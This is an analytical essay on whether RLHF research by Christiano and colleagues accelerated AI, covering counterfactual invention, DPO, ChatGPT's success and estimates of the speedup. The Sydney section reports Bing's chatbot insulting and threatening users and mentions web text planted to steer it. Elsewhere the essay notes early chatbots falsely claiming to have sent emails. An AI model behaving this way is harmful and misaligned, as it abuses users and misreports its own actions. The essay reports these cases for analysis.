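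Habryka's last complaint was about inconsistency. In the two years before ChatGPT, he had argued with several people about whether RLHF removed a bottleneck to selling AI. He recalls them saying that their work made a real difference and might well not happen without them, rather than that others would do it anyway. He also recalls that Christiano expected RLHF to have a smaller commercial effect than it did, because he thought that if it were so valuable, more people who wanted to advance capabilities would already have been working on it. Habryka said he might be misremembering some of the details.

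Christiano denied ever thinking that RLHF depended on his team, and nobody can settle who is right without a record of the conversations. But a researcher who defends the work by saying it would have happened within months anyway cannot also take credit for years of benefit from it.

Christiano thinks much of his disagreement with Habryka comes from a general difference in outlook. Christiano tends to explain technological change by fundamentals, such as how good the models are and how much money they can earn. He thinks Habryka gives chance a larger role, so that particular people and products make more of a difference.

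### The record before ChatGPT

Economists were inferring people's preferences from their choices long before RLHF, and computer scientists borrowed the approach for agents. In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published a method for training an agent with a person's positive and negative feedback. By 2017 there was enough research on reinforcement learning from preferences to fill a survey. One participant in a later online discussion noted that alignment researchers had themselves been talking about AI with a human-operated reward button for about ten years.

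Other people were close to combining human feedback with deep learning. In September 2017, three months after the paper by Christiano and colleagues appeared, a group that included Stone showed that people could train an agent to play the Atari game Bowling in about fifteen minutes. Their method built on Stone's earlier one and used ratings of the agent's behaviour instead of comparisons between clips. If OpenAI and DeepMind had not shown that human feedback could train a deep-learning agent, somebody else probably would have within a year.

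This fits a little awkwardly with Christiano's recollection that most of the field thought the approach impractical, though both can be true, because a few specialists can pursue an idea most of their field ignores. But the more widespread that scepticism was, the longer the field might have taken to adopt the method without a demonstration from two famous laboratories.

Other groups were also working on RLHF for language models at the same time as OpenAI. In the summer of 2019, researchers at MIT and Google described chatbots that learned from signs of how people felt about a conversation, such as the sentiment of their replies. They also penalised the chatbots for drifting from the original language model. That September, the same month Ziegler and colleagues published their GPT-2 results, another group trained a summariser on a reward learned from people's ratings of summaries. These projects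 were small, and the researchers could all have learned from the 2017 paper, so they aren't clear examples of independent invention. But they do show that people outside Christiano's circle would also have thought of using RLHF for language.

Google came closest to building a large alternative. It had announced the chatbots Meena in 2020 and LaMDA in 2021. People rated LaMDA's replies on whether they were sensible, specific, interesting and safe, and Google trained the model to predict these ratings. LaMDA then wrote several candidate replies, discarded any that it predicted people would find unsafe, and sent the best of the rest. This is a form of best-of-$n$ sampling that uses a learned model of human judgement, as RLHF does, but no reinforcement learning.

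LaMDA is the best evidence for Christiano's claim about substitutes, since Google had its own reasons to use human ratings and found its own way to use them. But the resulting product was not equivalent. Schulman remembers the Google systems as good at chat but used mainly for fun, with the model playing a character. They were not the kind of assistant that could help him rewrite his code. Some of that difference may come from the data and the underlying models rather than the lack of reinforcement learning.

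DeepMind is a partial exception to Habryka's claim that no other laboratory had a pipeline. It described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But DeepMind had helped write the 2017 paper, and Irving, who had started OpenAI's language work, was a senior author on Sparrow. DeepMind therefore fails Habryka's test of independence, much as Anthropic does.

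Once the method was public in 2017, nobody had any reason to invent it again, so the lack of a later second inventor is weak evidence that it depended on Christiano's team. Stronger evidence is that the companies with the most money and the largest models could have copied RLHF from published papers and mostly did not. Either they did not think it mattered yet, or they were slow to notice that it did.

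### Adoption afterwards

ChatGPT drew wide attention to RLHF. Less than eight months after its release, in July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, which it had trained with RLHF on more than a million human comparisons. Google's report on its Gemini models, in December 2023, also described RLHF. A large company could evidently build a working version within a year once it wanted one. But these companies had papers to follow and a popular product to show that the effort was worthwhile, so a team without either would probably have taken longer.

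Researchers then began to simplify the method. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which a group at Stanford published in May 2023, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It relies on a fact about the reward $R$ from the summarisation example. The model that earns the highest average $R$ is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one:

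$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that does the rescaling. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The formula for training a reward model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Developers can therefore put the language model's probabilities directly into that formula. If $y_w$ is the answer people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, training reduces

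$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the model has become four times as likely to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one. The quantity in brackets is $0.1 \times (\log 4 - \log 0.5)$, or about 0.21, which corresponds to a predicted 55% chance that people will choose the preferred answer. Training continues to move the two probabilities apart.

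DPO spread quickly. A paper from later in 2023 applies it to diffusion models, which generate images (the paper is listed in the "preference learning" directory on the writer Gwern Branwen's website). Meta used DPO for Llama 3 in 2024.

DPO's inventors derived it from the RLHF objective, and it learns from the same kind of human comparisons. It therefore shows that people could simplify RLHF once they had it, but not that they would have found it another way or developed something else in its place. Anthropic's use of an AI judge instead of a human one is closer to the substitute that Christiano's team had discussed, though Anthropic also developed it after years of experience with RLHF.

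The evidence that RLHF would have come eventually is very strong, and it would probably have come fairly soon after somebody had a language model good enough to sell as an assistant. The original team took about two years, from 2018 to 2020, to get from its first language experiments to a method that seemed ready for products. If Schulman's team had started from scratch after GPT-3 and worked no faster, it would have finished in 2022. That suggests a delay of perhaps two years, though a better starting model could have sped up the work. This estimate doesn't show how far the delay would have set back AI as a whole, because developers had many other ways to improve their models.

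### Neutral or harmful?

Another commenter on Christiano's post argued that the work on RLHF was not good, whether or not it was inevitable. The commenter reasoned that if people would have built RLHF without any concern for alignment, building it for the sake of alignment made no difference, so the work was neutral. If they would not have, the work was harmful because it made AI more capable.

Christiano rejected both parts of the argument. Even if RLHF was inevitable, he said, "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". He compared the commenter's reasoning to the claim that making language models larger has no effect on the arrival of human-level AI, because somebody would have done it anyway for other reasons. He thinks that in most of science and engineering, the main effect anybody has is getting something done earlier.

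He argued that if RLHF was not inevitable, the work had a harmful side effect, but that this does not make it harmful overall. Most things have some negative effects, he added, including LessWrong, so one has to estimate the harm and compare it with the benefits.

Christiano is right about the logic, since the commenter counted the harm from making RLHF possible and left out the benefits, which would also be larger if nobody else was going to build it. But a critic could reply that if doing things sooner matters a lot, then selling AI sooner matters as well, and it no longer helps much to say that others would have built RLHF.

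The commenter had also claimed that GPT and RLHF both began as alignment strategies, and found it suspicious that both then proved so useful for capabilities. Christiano said this was false of GPT. Google researchers with no special interest in alignment invented the transformer, and Alec Radford's work on pretraining at OpenAI had no connection with alignment either. A participant in the thread who had believed that GPT began as a safety project looked into its history and agreed with Christiano. This slightly strengthens the inevitability argument. The models that RLHF makes useful did not come from alignment research, so demand for something like RLHF would have arisen without that research.

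### A model of the delay

A simple model makes the effect of timing clearer. Suppose that without the originators, an equally good method would have arrived $D$ months later. For each month that the world has RLHF early, alignment research gains a benefit worth $b$, and faster AI does harm worth $c$. The researchers also gave up whatever they would have achieved by working on something else, which is worth $F$. The net value of their work is

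$$N = (b - c)\,D - F$$

The numbers in the table are invented. They illustrate a case in which each month of early access does more good ($b = 3$) than harm ($c = 2$), and the researchers' other projects would have been worth 10.

| Months early ($D$) | Benefit | Harm | Net value after subtracting 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 24 | 72 | 48 | 14 |
| 12 | 36 | 24 | 2 |
| 6 | 18 | 12 | −4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

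As $D$ falls, the harm and the benefit shrink in the same proportion. If each early month did more harm than good, a smaller $D$ would therefore reduce the net harm but could not turn it into a gain. A defender who shows that others would have built RLHF six months later has shown that the research did little harm. This is a defence against the charge that the research was a disaster, but not a reason to think it was worth doing.

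The last row is a bigger problem for the defence than the commenter's dilemma. If RLHF was about to appear anyway, the work took up several years that some of the few people then paid to work on alignment could have spent on other research.

### The value of being early

Christiano needs another premise to show a net benefit. One he offers is that his team had RLHF before companies could make much money with it, so alignment researchers had a while to learn from it first.

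Call the length of this quiet period $E$. After it, RLHF becomes valuable to companies, and they need a further $L$ months to build it for themselves, so $D = E + L$. The benefit to research accumulates throughout, but the harm accumulates only during the last $L$ months:

$$N = b\,(E + L) - c\,L - F$$

Now suppose each early month does more harm than good once companies can use the method, with $b = 2$, $c = 3$ and $F = 10$. Let the quiet period last 16 months, roughly the time from the paper by Stiennon and colleagues in September 2020 to January 2022, when OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its customers. If other companies would have needed another 12 months after that, the benefit is 56 and the harm is 36, so the net value after subtracting $F$ is 10. The earlier formula would have given −38 because it counts harm from the first month.

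So inevitability can help Christiano's case if companies would have built RLHF soon after it became valuable. With these numbers, the research is worthwhile only if they would have needed less than 22 months. Habryka's evidence matters here because, if the other large companies still had no pipeline in late 2022 because they hadn't understood what RLHF could do for them, they might have taken much longer, and the originators would be responsible for more of the acceleration.

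The quiet period does seem to have been commercially quiet. Nobody was going to sell a simulated robot that did backflips, and customers could not use a GPT-3 model until June 2020. It is harder to show that alignment researchers made good use of the time. Christiano himself says most of the follow-up work did not succeed at the scale of GPT-3. If each month of the quiet period was worth 0.5 instead of 2, the total benefit in the 12-month example falls to 32 and the net value becomes −14.

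*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a post summarising the survey by Casper and colleagues, is more pessimistic about what followed, arguing that RLHF seems to have suffered "capabilities capture" instead of leading to more robust methods. Some of the same researchers did use RLHF as a stepping stone, in the book-summarising and critique experiments. But companies have put far more effort into using RLHF to improve products than anybody has put into debate or recursive reward modelling.

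A defender could argue that the calculation overstates the harm, but would then need a reason not to discount the benefit in the same way. In his interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano guessed that if AI development slowed by a year, half a year or more of that delay would later be made up, because developers would then make the easy improvements faster. Halving the harm in the pessimistic example would raise the net value from −14 to 4. But alignment researchers can catch up too. A debate experiment that had to wait for RLHF could have gone faster later, with a better model to run it on. If catching up also halves the benefit, the net value falls to −12.

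### Did it lead developers to a cleaner method?

Christiano's phrase "in a different way" suggests a benefit that would not necessarily shrink as $D$ shrinks. If his team had a lasting influence on how companies train their models, the world would keep benefiting long after others would have built their own method. He hoped to avoid cruder fixes, which might have had "no knob to change the reward function".

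RLHF is useful because developers can change what they reward without changing the rest of the method, as OpenAI did when it corrected GPT-4's refusals. A list of banned words or a clever prompt gives them much less control, and either would be hard to turn into a method like debate.

A participant in another online discussion made the related argument that alignment researchers had once despaired of writing human values into a reward by hand, whereas people now assumed that large companies would train AI on human feedback. The participant credited safety researchers with speeding up this change and suggested that they also try versions of RLHF that a company would not, citing Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that had tried to get its reward model's error rate extremely low.

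But the other person in that discussion thought companies would use human feedback by default, and LaMDA supports that view. Google's method had adjustable parts, including separate predictions of quality and safety, and Google could have added reinforcement learning later. If the leading alternative already relied on predictions of human judgement, the field would not have been limited to word filters without the originators' work. Their work probably gave the field a more general version of the same idea a year or two sooner, and most of that benefit does shrink with $D$.

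## Was human feedback what made ChatGPT succeed?

Critics who say that RLHF sped up AI are mostly thinking of ChatGPT. It had 100 million users two months after its release, by one estimate reported in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023). Microsoft made a $10 billion deal with OpenAI and began building the technology into Office and the Bing search engine. If RLHF was behind that success, its originators bear some responsibility for the rush that followed. They bear much less if ChatGPT would have caught on just as well with simpler training, even if nobody else would have built RLHF for years.

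### Habryka's claim and Christiano's list

Christiano wrote in his 2023 post that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He said that imitation worked nearly as well and that developers could fix many of the obvious problems with cruder tricks. Habryka was baffled to read this two months after ChatGPT came out. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and credited it with most of the chatbot's success.

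Christiano thought other differences mattered much more:

- OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation with the person using it, while its earlier models were meant for software developers.
- Far more people could easily try it.
- Most people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, so they discovered several years of progress at once.

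He suspected that any large difference in ability came from improvements unrelated to RLHF. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had simply trained the model to imitate good dialogues.

Habryka was wrong about GPT-3, because ChatGPT was built on GPT-3.5, a considerably better model. But his argument still applies to the question of how GPT-3.5 would have done as a chatbot without RLHF, which he and Christiano also disagreed about. Habryka thought that writing enough good dialogues would have taken much more work than RLHF and given OpenAI less control over details such as keeping the model away from controversial remarks. He said this had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that written examples give finer control than ratings but produce a worse model, and that earlier chatbots had suffered mainly from much weaker underlying models.

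A weakness of Christiano's list is that RLHF could have contributed both to the chat window's success and to the decision to open it to everybody. A chat window is only an advantage if the model is good at chatting, and a company will only open it to everybody if it trusts the model not to cause a scandal. One commenter had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, the supervised version of GPT-3.5, and found its dialogue unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. Another had mainly noticed that ChatGPT kept track of longer conversations, and doubted that this had anything to do with RLHF.

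### How OpenAI made ChatGPT

Schulman's account partly supports both sides. He told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that he took up RLHF after OpenAI's safety team had applied it to summaries, around the time GPT-3 finished training, because he saw potential in the whole line of research. ChatGPT therefore descended directly from the work of Christiano and his colleagues, but his account doesn't settle whether it needed that work.

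In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have built ChatGPT with the fine-tuning service OpenAI sold to the public. Schulman answered "not exactly". He could not remember whether GPT-3.5 was available for fine-tuning at the time. If it was, he thought an outsider could have come "pretty close" with real work, but not with a single round of training on dialogues written by people. Even when those dialogues are excellent, a model has trouble matching them exactly, because they may not be the sort of thing it would write itself. He recommended several rounds, in which the model writes replies, people correct them, and the model trains on the corrected versions.

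This substitute for RLHF is more demanding than the one Christiano described. It needs no reward model or reinforcement learning, but people still have to respond to what the model writes, as they do in RLHF. By Schulman's account, Christiano was roughly right that OpenAI could have done without RLHF, and Habryka was right that good dialogues alone would not have been enough.

Schulman also gives the chat format more credit than Christiano did. OpenAI's instruction-following models had to complete a piece of text in a helpful way, which was a vague task for both the model and the people labelling its work. People already have an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so when the task became conversation, labellers found it easier to judge what the model should do, and the model behaved more consistently.

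It also helped the model recognise its limits. Early versions would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi. Schulman recalls that OpenAI fixed this with only about 30 examples in which the model explained that it could not do such things, and that the training carried over to abilities the examples did not mention.

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a hit. It had given the chatbot to 30 or 40 friends and relatives of staff, who, Schulman told Manke, "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it". GPT-4 had already finished training, so Schulman's colleagues were more excited about that model. Liam Fedus, who also worked on ChatGPT, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* that OpenAI had not wanted to oversell the chatbot as a fundamental advance. The company released it partly in the hope that the public would help find flaws.

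Schulman thought ChatGPT caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality. He thought it may also have just passed a threshold by making things up slightly less, and that people brought in more users by showing one another what to do with it. These reasons are close to Christiano's list, although Schulman was explaining his own product's success after the fact and had not predicted it.

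Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI released another model trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions. In the same interview with Patel, Schulman said he thought that adding a chat window to it would have produced something fairly close to ChatGPT, though the model was less factual and less aware of its limits. This supports Christiano's point about the importance of the chat window, but it doesn't show that packaging alone explains the success, because the earlier model was also trained with RLHF.

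### The two davinci models

That model was very probably text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. Comparing it with text-davinci-002 looks like a natural experiment, since both belong to the GPT-3.5 family and only text-davinci-003 went through RLHF. OpenAI trained the earlier model with supervised learning on human-written and top-rated answers, a method it called "FeedME", as a reader notes in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*.

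Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between the two models. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives some figures, but the company had supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003, so it had an interest in a good result.

The company asked both models to label 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, the supervised model got 91.6% right and the RLHF model 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, the RLHF model scored over 30% higher than the supervised model, and about as well as the supervised model had with examples. Scale AI's reviewers also looked at 100 explanations of the models' answers and preferred the RLHF model's about three-quarters of the time, even though only the supervised model had an example to follow.

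The RLHF model's summaries were about 65% longer than the supervised model's. When Scale AI asked for a single sentence, the RLHF model wrote 42 words on average, compared with 23 for the supervised model. Its poems also rhymed much better.

Researchers who tested six of OpenAI's models on 21 standard datasets found no steady improvement from one model to the next. They concluded that RLHF made answers read more like a person's but made the models worse at some of the tasks.

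These results suggest that RLHF did little to improve the model's underlying ability but made that ability considerably easier to use. The advantage nearly disappears for a business that tests its prompts carefully, because its engineers can supply examples. Someone who types a question into a web page supplies none, so the difference RLHF makes may be "modest" on a benchmark but larger in a consumer product.

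The two models may also have differed in more than their training method. OpenAI said that it generally trained each model on the best data it had at the time, so the later model, text-davinci-003, may have had better data. It may even have had additional pretraining. Any such differences probably made text-davinci-003 better, in which case the comparison exaggerates what RLHF contributed.

FeedME also relies on people's ratings, so comparing the two models shows what a reward model and reinforcement learning add to human ratings, but not how GPT-3.5 would have fared without any ratings. A critic who blames the safety researchers for getting OpenAI to collect ratings in the first place can count both models against them.

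For most of 2022, people wrongly believed that text-davinci-002 had been trained with RLHF. Under the forum post *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one commenter challenged the others to name anybody who had avoided the mistake between January, when OpenAI announced its instruction-following models, and October, when it published an index of how it had trained each one. The index lists both text-davinci-002 and its predecessor, text-davinci-001, as FeedME models, which means they were trained by supervised learning on rated outputs. OpenAI's customers apparently paid for supervised models for most of that year, and experts saw nothing in the outputs to make them suspicious. They had no RLHF version of GPT-3.5 to compare with, but this is still good evidence that supervised training on rated outputs was enough to sustain a business. It was not enough to attract the attention ChatGPT later did,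 though OpenAI had not tried offering such a model in a free chat window.

### Imitation against RLHF in other models

Developers have made cleaner comparisons by applying RLHF and supervised training to the same starting model. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported that labellers preferred the RLHF versions to supervised ones, and the supervised ones to GPT-3. The figures OpenAI published with the launch are more mixed, and they combine models of several sizes.

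| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised only | With RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Made things up when working from a supplied text | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Gave answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for nearly all the reduction in toxicity and most of the gain in suitable answers. The supervised models also made things up less than half as often as the RLHF models. Only RLHF helped on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. If Schulman is right that making fewer things up pushed ChatGPT over a threshold, this table doesn't clearly show that RLHF was responsible.

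Supporters of imitation often cite *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, mostly at Meta, trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote the other 250 themselves. They then asked people to compare the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. People judged LIMA's answer at least as good 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4.

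Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use. They rated half of LIMA's answers to 50 test prompts excellent and 12% failures. At first, LIMA lost track of the conversation within three exchanges in 6 out of 10 test dialogues. Adding 30 example dialogues to its training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. That fits Schulman's memory of how few examples it took to fix some of ChatGPT's faults, and it's very close to the experiment Christiano had imagined.

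However, LIMA came out half a year after ChatGPT and started from a different pretrained model, so the 65% does not isolate the effect of RLHF. The researchers also admitted that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often led to a weak answer. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

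Meta's Llama 2 team, led by Touvron and Martin, reached a different view two months later. Many of them had begun the project preferring supervised examples and distrusting reinforcement learning as unstable, but their 2023 paper reported that reinforcement learning proved highly effective, especially for its cost. After training on 27,540 written examples, the model often wrote as well as the annotators, so paying for more examples would have improved it little. Comparisons remained useful because people could still tell which of two answers was better when they could not have written either.

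Their explanation is relevant to Habryka's point about control. Annotators' answers vary in quality, and a model that imitates them learns the poor answers along with the good ones. A reward model quickly learns to give the poor ones low scores, and training then removes them, so on this account RLHF helps most with a model's worst answers.

Meta used a simpler method for part of what it called RLHF. In the first four of five rounds, the team used best-of-$n$ sampling and fine-tuned the model on the winning answers. It added PPO, the algorithm in OpenAI's recipe, only in the last round. The early rounds resemble FeedME with a reward model in place of the labellers. They are evidence that learning from judgements of the model's own answers works well, and weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is necessary.

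More recent research supports the same conclusion. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why models usually do better when they generate new answers and have a reward model score them than when they train directly on people's comparisons. This is surprising because the reward model contains no information that was not already in the comparisons. The researchers' preferred explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one, so a model can learn to judge from less data. When they made writing as easy as judging, for example by asking for two-word summaries, the advantage disappeared.

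Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, they trained a model to follow directions through city streets using compass points, then tested it with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy at each step of the new version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. But *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributed much of this kind of failure to training prompts that never varied. Supervised models trained with more varied prompts handled new instructions well. Neither study used human preferences, so they provide little evidence about ChatGPT in particular.

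Practitioners still think highly of imitation. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, from a course on these methods, recommends starting all work on a pretrained model by testing how much supervised examples can improve it, and notes that 1,000 to 10,000 good examples can be enough within a single field. Christiano's "nearly as well" is accurate for an average answer to an ordinary question.

### Why the worst answers matter

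An average can hide how often a model gives bad answers. A commenter on Christiano's post guessed that RLHF improves the good answers only modestly but does more to make bad ones less frequent. The commenter suggested that companies decide whether to launch a model largely on how often it gives bad answers.

Suppose two chatbots are equally good on average, but one says something appalling in 1 reply out of 10,000 and the other in 1 out of 100,000. A panel comparing a few hundred answers would probably see no difference. At 10 million replies a day, the first produces 1,000 appalling replies and the second 100, and journalists need only a handful to write a story.

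Meta's results support the guess. In one experiment, Meta kept Llama 2's helpfulness data fixed and gradually added comparisons about safety. The average helpfulness score stayed the same while the most unsafe answers became rarer. Meta's own reward models produced those scores, so the improvement may look larger than it was. OpenAI wrote of GPT-4 that although RLHF made its models "significantly safer", they remained brittle and behaved in undesired ways where the instructions to labellers had been too vague.

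Companies' decisions before ChatGPT fit the idea that bad answers keep them from offering language models widely. Google had kept LaMDA from the general public. In mid-November 2022, Meta released a demo of Galactica, a language model for science, and withdrew it three days later after users posted confident nonsense it had written. ChatGPT also wrote confident nonsense, but OpenAI kept it online. OpenAI had presented it more modestly than Meta had presented Galactica, but ChatGPT had also learned in training to refuse more requests and admit more mistakes. Nobody can say how much of that behavior OpenAI could have achieved by training on examples alone.

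### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a new version of Bing with a chat feature, known internally as Sydney, which seemed to answer the question. It insulted users, threatened some of them and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. The forum post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* collected examples, described them as worse than anything users had tricked ChatGPT into doing, and said the fine-tuning seemed surprisingly bad.

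The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had been too rushed to use RLHF and had instead fine-tuned a new OpenAI model on sample dialogues. Habryka argued that if the guess was right, Sydney showed what a company gets from the next best method, and that the result was "economically unviable". He expected Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

Another commenter accepted that Microsoft had not used RLHF, but thought it could have trained Sydney much better with supervised methods. Sydney often repeated itself, for instance, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, even though neither had been trained with RLHF. Habryka agreed that poor data might explain Sydney's problems, but was sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with supervised training alone, it would still fail much more catastrophically than ChatGPT.

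Branwen added that Sydney read live search results and that users were planting text on the web to steer it. Ordinary tests of language models do not include this, so they could not have predicted how Sydney would perform under these conditions. Sydney is also not a fair comparison with ChatGPT, which had no live search at the time.

There is a good theoretical reason to expect trouble from pure imitation in long conversations. The model learns from dialogues that go well, so once a conversation has gone wrong it has few examples of how to recover, and the bad replies already on the page make further ones more likely. Say that each reply has a probability $\varepsilon$ of derailing the conversation, and that the model never gets back on track. The expected number of bad replies in a conversation of $T$ replies is

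$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big)\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon\,T^2$$

as long as $\varepsilon T$ is small. A model that recovers immediately produces only $\varepsilon T$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a conversation of 20 replies contains about two bad ones without recovery and 0.2 with it.

Microsoft's first fix, limiting conversations to five replies, makes sense in these terms. In the example, four short conversations contain about 0.6 bad replies in total, compared with two in a single long one, even though the model is no better.

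Reinforcement learning can teach a model to recover from its mistakes because the model trains on its own writing, mistakes included. Supervised training can also do this if people correct the model in the situations it creates. Robotics researchers proposed that method in 2011, and Schulman's rounds of edited replies would work in much the same way. A failure of plain imitation therefore counts against Christiano's suggestion of good dialogues, but not against every alternative to RLHF.

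Later information about Sydney's training does not settle the dispute. In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing it without more training, because reducing its inaccurate and bizarre answers would take time. In early March Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the project, wrote that Bing's new conversation modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", so Habryka seems to have been right about the repair. But a later New Yorker article, drawing mostly on people at Microsoft, said that the company had also used RLHF before the launch, which would mean that Sydney was never an example of a chatbot without it.

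Schulman's memories of GPT-4 make that easier to believe. He told Patel that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions, which had been through RLHF, were sometimes amazing and sometimes "pretty unhinged", and clearly not ready for release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* distinguishes an early version trained to follow instructions from a later one also trained to be more helpful and harmless. OpenAI had years of experience with RLHF and still needed months to make GPT-4 presentable, so the strange behavior of an early GPT-4 at Microsoft is not strong evidence that it lacked RLHF.

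Sydney also shows that the risk of embarrassment doesn't always stop a company from releasing a chatbot. Microsoft had a warning but launched it anyway, then kept it running with shorter conversations. By then Microsoft was competing in a market that ChatGPT had opened, so it had more reason to take the risk than OpenAI had in November 2022. A ChatGPT trained only with supervised learning would have launched in the earlier, more cautious market. Since text-davinci-002 had served OpenAI's customers well, the company could probably have launched such a chatbot and drawn a large audience, but it would have given more bad answers and been more likely to be withdrawn, as Galactica was.

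## By how much did it speed up AI?

Christiano estimates that his own work sped up AI by a few days. He gave this estimate in a footnote added to his 2023 post long after publication, because readers such as Habryka and Nielsen had interpreted the post in very different ways. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, but for the effect of ChatGPT's release.

### Christiano's own share

The footnote covers Christiano's work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on both RLHF and early language models. He guesses that this work put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top 10. He also guesses that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He calls these wild guesses and says there is room for debate in either direction.

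The arithmetic is right. Four years is 1,461 days, so 0.3% is about four days and 0.5% is about a week. The estimate assumes that a day gained in 2018 makes powerful AI arrive a day sooner. The speedup would be larger if early progress compounds and smaller if the field would have caught up anyway.

The ranking gives another rough check, because everyone ranked above Christiano must have sped up AI at least as much as he did. If he ranked 100th and contributed 0.3%, the top 100 together contributed at least 30%, which seems high for a field that also depends on faster chips and more money. If he ranked 20th with the same contribution, the top 20 contributed at least 6%, which is easier to believe.

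He has a general reason to expect a small speedup. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI, they are not trying to speed it up, and each extra researcher adds less when many people are already working on the same thing. Suppose a team makes up 1% of a field whose progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers. Without the team, progress would be 0.5% slower, a delay of about a week over four years.

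That example's weakness is that it treats the team as average. Christiano's team worked at one of the leading AI companies, on a method the company then used in its most famous product. He accepts that the details of a case can overturn his general expectation, though he thinks most of the safety researchers who make this complaint do not consider those details realistically.

His estimate also doesn't measure the effect of RLHF, because it includes his work on language models, which he considers a better target for critics, and leaves out the contributions of Irving, Stiennon, Ouyang and the rest of the team.

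### From $10 billion to 16 weeks

In early 2023, Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. He thought it did so by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's valuation, and he credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. When he saw how quickly ChatGPT had gained users, he raised his estimate of its impact by 50%.

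Christiano thought $10 billion was unreasonable. He thought people were sooner or later going to find out how good language models had become, probably when GPT-4 came out. It would make more sense, in his view, to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

He also thought Habryka's way of assigning credit would account for far more investment than there was. Investment also depended on OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to pay, how well transformers worked and the release of GPT-3. Crediting each of these with tens of billions of dollars would produce an absurdly high total.

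Habryka answered with a calculation:

- He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. About $100 billion of this went to new companies, and the rest was spending inside large ones such as Google and Microsoft.
- He thought investment varied by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. That left $50–125 billion for products to explain.
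- ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8–20% of the part that products explain, which he found believable for the biggest AI product in years.

Another commenter thought these totals were inflated. If an employee costs $300,000 a year and needs twice that in equipment, $50 billion pays for about 55,000 people, and the companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 each. The commenter guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion in total.

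Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. Christiano said he could probably agree to an increase of ten billion dollars, which is 2–5% of Habryka's total. He guessed that a 2–5% increase in total investment would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. After allowing for other effects, he estimated that without the ChatGPT release, such AI would arrive one to four weeks later.

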